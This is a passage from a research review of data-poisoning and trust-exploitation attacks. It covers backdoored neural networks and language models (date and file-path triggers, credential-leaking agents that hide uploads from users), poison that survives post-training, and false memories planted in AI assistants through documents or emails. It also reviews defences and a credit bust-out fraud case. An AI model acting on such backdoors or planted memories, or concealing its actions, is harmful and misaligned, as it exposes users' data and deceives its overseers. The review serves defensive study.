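The third task was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, the participant decided how much money to invest with the adversary, the investment grew, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary learned to maximise its own earnings and another to divide the money fairly, and both did well. This game comes closest to Kreps's model of Alice and Bob, because participants can raise the stakes themselves after the adversary treats them well. But the game is short and the sums are small, so we can't infer from it whether someone would be as easy to lead over months or with their savings at risk.

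### Did the stakes rise?

The detector experiments did include a harmful act after the teaching phase, either a flood, a false sensor reading or a piece of malware. But they counted how many attacks succeeded, not how much harm each would do. The emails that the SpamBayes researchers tried to block came from an ordinary collection of office mail, so the valuable contract was only an example. Rakhsha and colleagues' study has no separate exploitation phase, and Dezfouli and colleagues' first task offered the same reward throughout. Only the trust game let the stakes grow in response to earlier behaviour, and the participant controlled them.

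Higher stakes can change whether the attack works. In the network experiments, every simulated flood had the same size. The remainder that PCA measures is proportional to that size, so if the normal directions have turned to within 30 degrees of the route, a flood of 100 leaves a remainder of 50 and a flood of 200 leaves 100. To hide the larger flood equally well, the adversary would have to reduce the angle to about 14 degrees, which takes more junk traffic and raises the risk of discovery. But a false login or a fraudulent payment may look the same to a detector however much money is involved, so in those cases the adversary could raise the stakes without further teaching.

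## Experiments with poisoned training data for neural networks

The malware experiment relied on a backdoor, which neural networks pick up easily. Training adjusts a network in many small steps to reduce its errors on the examples it sees, and these adjustments strengthen any pattern that helps predict the answer, whether or not the pattern makes sense.

Suppose a bank trains a network on 100,000 payments, including 250 fraudulent ones that an adversary has planted with an odd reference code and the label "honest". A network that ignores the code gets all 250 wrong by those labels, so training pushes it to treat the code as a sign of honesty, which gets them right. This rule causes no errors on the other payments because none of them contains the code. On test payments without the code, the network gives the same answers as one that ignores the code.

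The clean examples also help the adversary, because the network learns from them when not to misbehave. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to leak a user's credentials under a certain condition. When they used at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor misbehaved on no more than 2 percent of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

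*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The adversary takes a fraction π of one class, shifts each point a set distance in a chosen direction (the trigger) and relabels it as the other class. Accuracy on ordinary data changes only in proportion to π², so if π is 1 percent, the change is of the order of one in 10,000. The change is this small because the poison makes the neuron slightly worse on one class and slightly better on the other, and the two effects nearly cancel.

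As the poisoned fraction π of the training data shrinks, the trigger's strength has to grow as 1/√π if the neuron only weighs its inputs, but only as 1/π^(1/4) if it can also learn a feature of its own. An adversary who plants a hundredth as many points needs a trigger 10 times as strong against the first neuron, but only about 3 times as strong against the second. Seddik and Seddik found a similar gap in small image networks, so the ability to learn features, which makes neural networks useful, also lets an adversary backdoor them with a weaker trigger.

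Poisoned data can make a network misjudge one chosen input, misbehave when a trigger appears, or become fragile on every input.

### One chosen input

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) made networks mistake one particular photograph of a bird for a dog. They did this by slightly altering 500 correctly labeled pictures of dogs, or 1 percent of the 50,000 training images. Such attacks succeeded 40 to 90 percent of the time across several network designs and pairs of classes. Overall accuracy barely changed unless they altered as many as 10 percent of the images. They also succeeded more than 15 percent of the time against Google's commercial training service, whose methods customers cannot see, after altering 0.5 percent of the images.

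The adversary doesn't have to alter the photograph of the bird, but has to know in advance exactly which photograph the network will classify. The attack therefore suits someone who can predict the important decision in detail. This takes even more foresight than blocking a rival's email by guessing half its words.

### Fragile everywhere

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Poisoning*, tried to make networks that perform normally in testing but fail when something slightly disturbs their inputs. Their method depends on the loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is and that training tries to reduce. If an image changes by a small amount h, the loss changes by roughly

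slope × h + ½ × curvature × h²

Training lowers the loss on the training images but doesn't directly control how steeply the loss rises around them. Suppose that at one image the slope of the loss is zero and the loss is 0.1, which means the network gives the right answer a probability of about 90 percent. With a curvature of 2, a disturbance of 0.1 raises the loss to 0.11 and the probability stays at about 90 percent. With a curvature of 200, the same disturbance raises the loss to 1.1 and the probability falls to 33 percent. Testing on undisturbed images would not reveal the difference.

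He and colleagues altered the training images by amounts too small to notice, chosen to keep the loss low and increase the curvature. They then measured the smallest disturbance that caused an error, as a percentage of the size of the image.

| Images and network | Ordinary accuracy, clean → poisoned | Smallest harmful disturbance, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 72% → 72% | 0.28% → 0.09% |
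| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 81% → 76% | 1.24% → 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% → 75% | 1.19% → 0.32% |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 94% → 89% | 2.57% → 1.24% |

Random noise also reduced accuracy more in the poisoned networks than in the clean ones. With VGG16, it lowered the clean network's accuracy from 89 to 80 percent and the poisoned network's from 75 to 45 percent.

The attack is less stealthy than He and colleagues suggest. Accuracy stayed within a point of normal on TinyImageNet, but an operator who knows that VGG16 usually reaches 89 percent on CIFAR-10 would notice a drop to 75. The tests with random noise used only CIFAR-10, where ordinary accuracy had already dropped. The adversary also needs access to the whole training set, which a company that sells data might have but an ordinary contributor would not.

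The poisoning makes evasion easier in the exploitation phase because the adversary has to disturb an input only slightly. But fog or a dirty lens may also cause errors, so the owner could discover the weakness before the adversary uses it.

A forerunner of this attack targeted networks protected by adversarial training, in which developers train a network on deliberately disturbed images so that it learns to resist such disturbances. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a "stability attack" that undermines this protection. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned network's ordinary accuracy rose from 82 to 88 percent, while its accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 47 to 35 percent. An operator who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have thought the network had improved, just as the poisoned traffic monitor seemed to improve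 when its false alarms became rarer.

The attack strengthens faint features of the training images. Suppose a faint feature points to the right answer with strength 1, and a disturbance can shift that strength by 2. Adversarial training normally teaches the network to ignore this feature, because a disturbance can turn 1 into −1. If the adversary raises the feature's strength to 3 in the training images, even the worst disturbance leaves it at 1, so the network learns to rely on the feature. When the network is in use, the strength is 1 again, and a disturbance can reverse it.

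### Names as triggers

In 2020, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, planted 50 examples among the about 67,000 used to train a program to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The trigger was the title of a James Bond film. When the planted examples contained the title, the program classified every negative test sentence about the film as positive. When the examples shared no words with the title, searching the data for it would not have found them, but the attack still worked on 49 percent of the sentences. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

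In this attack, honest reviewers supply the trigger whenever they mention the film. The attack is therefore an exception to NIST's rule that a backdoor requires the attacker to control both the training data and the later inputs.

### How many documents it takes

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. They then teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests in post-training. Larger models learn from more text, and earlier work assumed that an adversary would have to control a fixed share of it, such as 0.1 percent.

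Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not.

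For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text, about a sixth of the share that Vassilev gives. To control 0.1 percent of that text, an adversary would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour, because they could measure it without post-training. They also planted a more dangerous backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model, or training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it complied with harmful requests containing the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

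Pallakonda and colleagues found the same in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, but their backdoor required more poisoned examples. The model never learned it from fewer than 750, even when those made up almost half of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. Chance also affected the outcome. In four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent, although the final training losses were almost identical. An adversary who can't test the finished model may therefore not know whether the poisoning worked.

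Even 1,000 examples can be far too few when an adversary can poison only the pretraining text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models on poisoned text and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the adversary's choice. In single runs with a rare string of symbols as the trigger, models produced the harmful command on 20 percent of test requests with about 500,000 poisoned documents, and on 1.4 percent with 2,500. A request counted if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. The number of documents needed may stay constant as models grow, but it depends heavily on the behaviour, the trigger and the later training.

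*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies larger models than Souly and colleagues trained, from a family with up to 24 billion parameters. The family's pretraining included a backdoor that switches the output from English to French or German after three Latin words. Backdoors can therefore work in models of that size too, but this result doesn't establish how few poisoned documents are enough to create one.

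### Does the lesson survive later training?

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to produce harmful text in response to cues such as a stated year, and the behaviour persisted through safety training. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a review of backdoor research. But Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned the models directly, so their result doesn't show that an outsider could plant the behaviour through web pages.

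The report also summarises a 2024 study in which poisoned data made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining text. Producing gibberish, expressing false beliefs and revealing the user's prompt all measurably persisted through post-training. Complying with harmful requests did not persist as strongly.

The strongest evidence that backdoors survive later training comes from Hu and colleagues. Their second trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear on a particular company's computers. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining text and used only clean data afterwards. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor worked on 92.0 percent of test requests after instruction training, 91.3 percent after training on human preferences and 92.7 percent after practice on computer tasks. After the last stage, it worked on 51.9 percent of requests in the 1.7-billion-parameter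 model and 13.1 percent in the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

These percentages are again the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. A success rate of 92.7 percent over 32 attempts is compatible with an average chance of about 8 percent per attempt. That is enough for an adversary who can wait while thousands of users work with the agent, but poor odds for one who needs the agent to fail at one particular moment.

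The form of the poison made a large difference. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a routine technical fix, produced the 92.7 percent. Sample conversations in which an assistant followed the rule produced only 3.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites the habit learned from the conversations but never corrects the belief about what to do that is learned from the prose.

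Clean training can suppress what the adversary taught. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues taught models to favour one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining text raised the preference for the favoured brand by about 20 percentage points at every model size. After clean fine-tuning, the effect shrank to 7.4 points in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 2.6 points in the largest (1.3 billion).

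Survival increased with size in Hu and colleagues' experiments and decreased with size in Graf and colleagues'. The form of the poison may explain part of the difference, since Graf and colleagues planted questions with answers, which resemble the sample conversations that worked badly for Hu and colleagues. The trigger may also matter, because ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model answers questions in general but may never include the rare condition that sets off a backdoor.

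### Teaching through ratings

Many developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer either trains the model directly on these comparisons or first trains a reward model to predict them. An adversary can poison the comparisons by preferring the harmful answer whenever a trigger appears in the prompt.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested how such ratings interact with earlier poisoning. They fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2 percent) made the models comply with more than 90 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer. Clean preference training then reduced this rate to almost zero in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

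The backdoor was still present but dormant. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 0.5 percent of the refusals for the smallest model, about 23 examples, and then up to 1 percent of the direct comparisons, the attack succeeded almost every time. Without the earlier poison, they had to corrupt 2 percent of the comparisons to reach 100 percent success. When they used a reward model, corrupting even 5 percent of the comparisons had little effect alone, but it reactivated a backdoor planted by earlier fine-tuning.

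A developer who tested each stage separately could therefore conclude that neither poisoned dataset was dangerous. Ratings also suit an adversary because they come late in training, so less clean training follows. If the developer keeps collecting ratings, the adversary can reinforce a lesson that has begun to fade.

This experiment gave the adversary more power than an ordinary user has. Sanderson and colleagues replaced comparisons in a fixed dataset, whereas a user can rate only the answers the model generates. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* works within that limit, so it is closer to what an outsider could do.

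### Getting planted text into the training data

Most of these experiments start with the poison already in the training data. Graf and colleagues instead estimated how likely a comment on a web page is to get there. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. They then replaced some of the comments in their own copies of the pages, so as not to harm real sites, and ran the copies through an open set of cleaning programs. The programs that extract text kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those survived the quality filters. The overall chance is therefore

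0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent per page. To get 250 comments into the training data, an adversary would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An adversary who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, provided that the sites accepted the posts and the archive collected the pages afterwards.

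However, 250 comments contain much less text than 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The planted comments averaged about 38 words, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from poison meant to produce gibberish, but preserved about two thirds of the false claims about brands. Producing gibberish, the behaviour that 250 documents were enough to teach, may thus be one of the easiest to remove by accident.

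By the same estimate, inserting the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiments would require attempts on almost 400 million random pages. An adversary with a better way to get documents into the data would need fewer attempts, but Hu and colleagues' most striking result is far from demonstrating that someone could do this with web comments.

### Dates, places and high stakes

A trigger can also be a situation that arises without the adversary's help, such as the arrival of a particular year. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, agents completed ordinary computer tasks correctly when the system date was before 2026. When the date was in 2026, they still did the tasks but also uploaded the user's credentials in at least 99.6 percent of cases. When the agents gave their most likely answers, they never mentioned the upload to the user. The original model, shown the same upload,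 mentioned it more than 90 percent of the time, so the agents had learned not to mention it.

Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to check each command at first, then approve commands automatically as the agent keeps doing good work. This resembles Lukyanov's model, in which a clean record leads to fewer inspections. A date trigger gives the agent time to earn that trust. If nobody retrains the model, persistence is close to 1, because the backdoor stays in the parameters until the owner replaces the model.

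But the adversary in this attack trains and publishes the whole model, and half the conversations in the main training set were poisoned. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most research assumes at most 5 percent of the data is poisoned, because an outsider controls little of it, whereas a malicious model builder could poison all of it. The date-trigger result is therefore stronger evidence about the risk of trusting a model's supplier than about what outsiders can teach a model through their inputs.

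Other researchers have used events and places as triggers. Price and colleagues (2024) made models respond to news headlines from after the models' training data ended. Hu and colleagues used a file path that identifies a particular company's computers, and the backdoor worked equally well with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text. The adversary could also wait until long after the teaching phase to decide what the attack should do, because it could still replace the program that the agent downloads.

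A date or place works as a substitute for high stakes if the adversary knows when or where the important decision will be made. None of these experiments used a trigger that directly represents high stakes, such as a large sum of money or a medical emergency. To respond to a large payment, a model would have to recognise the amount in different currencies and wordings and judge whether it is large in that context. Hu and colleagues' agents only had to recognise a word in a file path. It is not yet known whether poisoned pretraining text can teach a lasting response to a more complex condition.

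## Experiments with assistants that remember earlier sessions

Poisoning a model's training data takes hundreds of documents or more, and the adversary must then wait for a developer to train on them. An assistant with a memory can learn something false from a single email. During or after each session, the assistant or a separate program writes notes about the user. In a later session, the system looks up notes that seem relevant and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers, so new notes can change the model's behaviour even though its parameters stay the same.

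*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an outsider who emails an office worker to say that a colleague has a new address. The worker's assistant saves the address, and when the worker later asks it to email the colleague, the message goes to the outsider. The outsider's email doesn't have to contain any command, and the worker triggers the mistake with an ordinary request.

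### Written, retrieved and used

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide the attack into three stages. The system has to write the false memory, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. The overall chance of success is

P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if written and retrieved)

In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote 94.0 percent of the false memories, a second model retrieved 95.7 percent of those, and GPT-5.4 used 45.6 percent of the ones retrieved. Overall, 41 percent of the false memories got through all three stages, and halving the rate at any one stage would halve that share.

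In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments, the adversary controls only a document that the user asks the assistant about. It can't see the memory or the parameters and isn't present in the later session. The researchers made 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory to plant. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, such as news, court cases, patents and computer code. Five hundred of the memories concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances, and the other 200 were meant to make the assistant do something, such as upload files to an outside server. The researchers searched for a wording that worked by having a language model propose versions and then, in a separate role, criticise the failures. This produced a template that can carry any false memory, so the adversary doesn't need a new attack for each document.

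| Model | Wrote false memories about the user | Wrote false memories meant to cause actions | Acted on a retrieved memory in a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

The attack succeeded with Claude for 13 of the 200 action memories (6.5 percent), or 15 if success with any of several wordings counts. When Claude wrote nothing to memory, it often told the user about the attempt, while the other models usually just answered the user's question. Such a warning can expose the adversary, who could otherwise try again.

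These rates also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 wrote fewer false memories when it received documents and memory tools in the format used for Claude or Gemini. Every model's rate fell when a separate program wrote the memories, because that program received only the conversation and could store a false claim from the document only if the assistant's reply included it. Given the same conversations, five such programs stored between 24 and 64 percent of the false memories.

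The attack also worked on the companies' own websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. Pulipaka and colleagues picked these attempts from attacks that had already succeeded, so the results show that the weakness exists in real products but not how common it is.

For the later stages, the researchers tested 400 of the memories in new sessions without the original document. To get enough memories for every model, they directly asked each model to save them, and when a model refused, they used another model's version. Claude's 60 percent therefore measures what it does with memories it would seldom have written.

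According to the paper's tables, the models retrieved a memory in 94 to 98 percent of the agent tasks related to it, and once they had retrieved it, they acted on it 60 to 89 percent of the time. The paper's introduction presents the second range as a retrieval rate. In unrelated tasks, the models acted on the memory 6 to 17 percent of the time, and the average over all 1,200 tests was 45.5 percent.

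Pulipaka and colleagues also followed false memories through all three stages in five of the models, with a separate model choosing which memories to retrieve. In conversations related to the memory, the attack's success rate ranged from 41.0 percent for GPT-5.4 to 73.9 percent for Gemini. In related agent tasks, it was 60 to 66 percent for four models and 3 percent for Claude. The highest rates were 1 percent in unrelated conversations and 5 percent in unrelated tasks. These figures are approximate, because GPT-5.4 wrote about 80 percent of the action memories here and 97 percent in the main test.

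The attack is hard to find because it affects related tasks much more than unrelated ones, so routine tests on other subjects would show almost nothing. The user triggers it by raising the right subject, as honest reviewers did when they named the James Bond film in Wallace and colleagues' experiment.

### How the design of the memory affects persistence

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests how long a false memory lasts, which a test in one later session can't show. The researchers ran up to 60 sessions in order, with each session adding to the same memory. Their 155 sequences cover tasks in office work, travel, banking and team chat. They added the poison once, usually to something the agent read in the first session, and then gave the agent ordinary tasks.

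The researchers compared five open-source memory systems. In some sequences the memory started empty, and in others it already held about 48 harmless conversations. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for an empty memory first, then for a prefilled one. All the figures come from sequences that mix all four kinds of task.

| System | What it keeps | Later sessions that retrieved the poison | Later tasks in which the agent did what the adversary wanted |
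|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | a note on each session, linked to related notes | 70% → 38% | 8.2% → 4.7% |
| Graphiti | whole sessions, and facts about how things are related | 13% → 5% | 2.7% → 1.5% |
| Letta | a short core memory that the model always sees, and an archive | 56% → 8% | 14.3% → 0% |
| Mem0 | facts extracted from each session | 38% → 19% | 6.4% → 2.6% |
| Memora | extracted facts, linked to whole sessions | 74% → 44% | 8.4% → 5.3% |

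Graphiti nearly always stored the poison, but its search returns only the short facts, so the poison often didn't reach the model. Mem0 stored a trace of the poison in only about half of these runs, probably because its extraction step dropped it in the others. Memora can follow a link from a harmless fact to the full session it came from, and so retrieve poison that its search missed.

Of the five systems, Letta had the most persistent poison when its memory was empty and the least persistent when it was full. With an empty memory, its agent still did what the adversary wanted in about 15 percent of tasks more than 30 sessions later, while the effect declined in the other four systems, probably because the model sees Letta's core memory in every session. With a full memory, the poison seldom reached the core memory, and the agent never acted on it.

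Timing mattered in a similar way when each sequence contained only one kind of task. Moving the poison from the first session to the middle of the sequence cut the share of affected tasks from 46 to 7 percent for Letta but raised it slightly for Mem0, from 21 to 25 percent. An adversary facing a design like Letta's would therefore do better to reach the assistant while it is new. Wang and Chaudhuri also found that acting early helps the adversary against classifiers whose step sizes shrink quickly.

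Rewriting what the assistant reads before storing it gives some protection. Torres and colleagues tested 16 attacks on five memory systems, each with four models, in a simulated office week of 32 emails and calendar events. The systems stored about 98 percent of the false memories, and these changed the agent's behaviour about 60 percent of the time. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite their inputs first, ever failed to store a false memory. ExpeL was also the least likely to act on one, doing so 28 to 63 percent of the time depending on the model, because it keeps records of how it did earlier tasks and treats them as examples rather than facts. Yet it followed plain commands hidden in its inputs 92 percent of the time, far more often than the other systems.

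In the MemoryDojo tests, the false memory seems to have had less effect in a full store mainly because it had to compete with other memories for retrieval. It may still be in the store and be retrieved when the user raises its subject. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a search that returned only the five closest of 40 to 60 memories found the false one at least 90 percent of the time when the user's request was related to it. None of the three studies tested whether a later correction, such as a genuine email from the colleague, would remove or outweigh the false memory.

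Acting on a false memory can also help it survive, because the agent may write a new note about what it did. With payloads that Yang and colleagues had optimised for each system, 37 to 63 percent of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one such copy or rewritten version. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an attacker waits because using a weakness makes it less likely to survive. If using a false memory makes it more likely to survive, the attacker has no reason to wait. This holds only while nobody notices, and a misdirected contract would probably lead to questions.

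### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the model's instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a short general warning, a longer one that an automatic search had improved, and markers around each document that label it as untrusted. They then let the adversary adapt its wording to each defence. The table gives the share of false memories about the user that each model still wrote.

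| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 93.2% | 90.4% | 98.8% | 96.6% |
| Improved warning | 2.6% | 15.2% | 64.6% | 25.2% |
| Markers | 84.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 67.4% |
| General warning and markers | 26.4% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 56.4% |

No defence was best for every model. The improved warning worked well for GPT-5.4 and badly for Kimi, while the reverse was true of the markers. Against the adversary that hadn't adapted, the improved warning had held Kimi to 6.2 percent, so a test with only a fixed attack would have greatly overstated the warning's value. Gemini wrote almost nothing under any of these defences, and Claude wrote almost nothing except under the general warning.

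The warnings caused few problems in ordinary use. In 840 tests with a direct request to remember something, the models wrote a memory every time but one, and 95 percent of the memories matched the request. But these requests came without a document, so the tests don't show whether the markers would stop a user from saving something useful from a document.

A second defence screens each memory before the system stores it. One of Torres and colleagues' screens labels each memory by origin, with a score o of 1.0 for the user, 0.8 for a colleague, 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted sender. It also gives each type of content a score t, such as 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow and 0.1 for contact details. It rejects a memory if

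t × (1 − o) ≥ 0.6

or if the memory doesn't seem useful enough. An instruction from an untrusted sender scores 0.8, so the screen rejects it. A new email address from the same sender scores only 0.08 and gets through, although it can do as much damage. Even a change of workflow scores 0.56. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, this screen admitted 70 to 84 percent of false memories phrased as facts or polite requests.

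The strictest screen uses seven criteria, including whether the memory could change the agent's behaviour, and a second model checks the first model's verdict. It admitted 15 percent on average with three of the models, but 77 percent with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. When Torres and colleagues also screened memories at retrieval, the attack's overall success rate fell below 12 percent, or 20 percent with Llama. A-MEM's score for how closely its answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by at most 0.04. ExpeL lost more as the screens grew stricter. Every screen requires extra model calls.

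The adversary didn't know about the screens and tried each attack separately. If attempts were independent, ten emails with a 12 percent chance each would give a 72 percent chance that at least one worked. The true figure may be lower, because similar emails would probably fail for similar reasons. But an adversary who can keep sending emails also has time to vary them.

Scanners that look for hidden commands tend to miss attacks phrased as plain statements. When Torres and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to flag suspicious messages, it caught 85 percent of those phrased as orders but only 6 percent of those phrased as facts or polite requests. The best scanner in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests found nearly every planted passage with no false alarms, but those passages came from 20 fixed templates that mostly gave explicit instructions.

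Pulipaka and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect poisoned documents from a model's internal activity as it processes them. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen poisoned document a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single-layer probes reached 0.93 to 0.99 in six open models after training on versions of only 125 documents. Probes trained on one model did no better than guessing on another until the researchers mapped one model's activity onto the other's. The transferred probes then reached 0.74 to 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for similar probes trained on the target model itself.

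A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 might catch 95 percent of poisoned documents and flag 5 percent of clean ones. If one document in 10,000 is poisoned, it would raise about 500 false alarms for each poisoned document it catches. The clean documents also contained no inserted text, so the probes may have learned to recognise any embedded request to save a memory. They could then miss a false fact in an ordinary email.

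### Stakes and confirmation

Pulipaka and colleagues tested some actions that would be serious outside a simulation, such as sending private files to an outsider or making a security alarm much less sensitive. Memories meant to cause data theft were among the hardest to plant in every model, but once stored, every model acted on them more often than on any other kind. The danger was apparently easier to recognise in a suspicious document than in a note that looked like the user's own preference, so it is better to check a memory when it is written than when it is used.

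MemoryDojo mostly measures small harms, such as a $10 transfer, an unwanted email and a hotel recommendation. Its optimisation also rewards payloads that make the agent misbehave in as many tasks as possible, which gives users many chances to notice. An adversary waiting for a big opportunity would prefer a memory that leaves small payments alone and redirects a large one. A memory could state that condition in plain words, so the condition may be easier to teach through memory than through training data. None of these studies tested such a memory or compared the same false memory at low and high stakes.

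They also didn't measure whether asking the user for confirmation would have prevented the harm. Confirmation would probably stop many actions the user never asked for, such as the $10 transfer to a strange account. The closest evidence comes from Torres and colleagues, who planted memories meant to make agents exceed their limits, for example by sending emails without the user's review. When the memories were politely worded, agents seldom acted on them, so a rule that the user must approve each email might still hold under this kind of poisoning.

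Approval gives less protection when the user asked for the action and only a detail is wrong. A worker who wants to send a contract to a colleague will see the colleague's name and a plausible address, and may remember hearing that the address had changed. Users may also stop reading approval requests after the assistant has worked well for months, as Pallakonda and colleagues expect. Showing that the address came from an outside sender would help, but the worker can be sure only by checking a source the adversary can't alter, for instance by phoning the colleague on a number they already had.

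## Cases from systems in use

The closest real-world match to the whole attack is a form of credit fraud called a "bust-out". A fraudster invents a person, borrows small sums in that person's name and repays them on time. Lenders take the invented person for a reliable customer and raise the credit limit. Once the limit is high enough, the fraudster borrows all of it and disappears.

### Borrowers who do not exist

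The learning system in this fraud consists of the credit bureaus, which keep a file on each borrower, and the lenders, who use those files to set credit limits. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes the teaching phase. The first lender usually rejects the invented applicant because the credit bureau has no history for them. But the lender's inquiry makes the bureau open a file, which then serves as evidence that the person exists. The fraudster keeps applying until a lender agrees, then repays punctually for months or even years. To speed this up, the fraudster can pay someone with a good account to add the invented person as an authorised user, who then inherits part of the account's history.

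Teaching the system costs the fraudster little, because a fraudster who pays the whole bill each month keeps the goods and usually owes no interest. The teaching also raises the stakes, as good behaviour did with Kreps's Alice, so the fraudster doesn't have to wait for an important event.

In February 2013, federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people with running such a scheme. According to *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, the ring created more than 7,000 false identities and used them to get more than 25,000 credit cards. Confirmed losses exceeded $200 million, or about $8,000 per card and $29,000 per false identity. The office reports that 19 people have since pleaded guilty.

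It is unclear how much of the teaching was done through real repayments. The prosecutors emphasised false reports, which the ring sent to the credit bureaus through sham companies to make the invented people look creditworthy. The Federal Reserve says that the ring also obtained thousands of cards with low limits and raised the limits by making small purchases and regular payments. Bobkoff (2013), in *Feds Bust Huge Credit Fraud Ring*, likewise reports that the ring made payments responsibly at first. False reports are quicker than real repayments, but they require a company that the bureaus accept as a source.

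The case met all five conditions for the attack. The ring could put data into the credit files and choose when to borrow, and its good records lasted until it was ready to use them. It spent millions of dollars on mailing addresses and credit reports, but it stole far more.

Ordinary checks seldom catch invented identities. The Federal Reserve cites an industry estimate that traditional fraud models fail to flag 85 to 95 percent of the applicants later identified as probably invented. When a criminal impersonates a real person, the victim usually notices and complains, but there is nobody to complain about the use of an invented name. Many fraudsters attach the invented name to a child's Social Security number, and the child may not find out until applying for a first loan.

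Card payment processors noticed fraud at some of the ring's sham businesses and closed their accounts, but the ring opened new ones. The ring operated for at least six years according to Bobkoff, and for more than ten according to the Federal Reserve. Neither Bobkoff nor the Federal Reserve explains what led investigators from these separate frauds to the whole ring.

Estimates of the total cost of such fraud vary widely. The Federal Reserve cites a consultancy's figure of $6 billion for US lenders in 2016, averaging about $15,000 per case, which implies some 400,000 cases. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) cites the anti-fraud company FiVerity's figure of more than $35 billion for 2023. The two figures may not be comparable, because experts disagree about what counts as this kind of fraud.

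### Sellers with good ratings

A seller on an online marketplace could use the same method. Suppose a seller delivers 400 phone cases at $5 each, then takes payment for five laptops at $1,000 each and sends nothing. Even after all five laptop buyers complain, 98.8 percent of the seller's ratings are positive, although honest sales make up only 29 percent of the total value. Buyers don't complain until a delivery is overdue, and by then all five may have paid.

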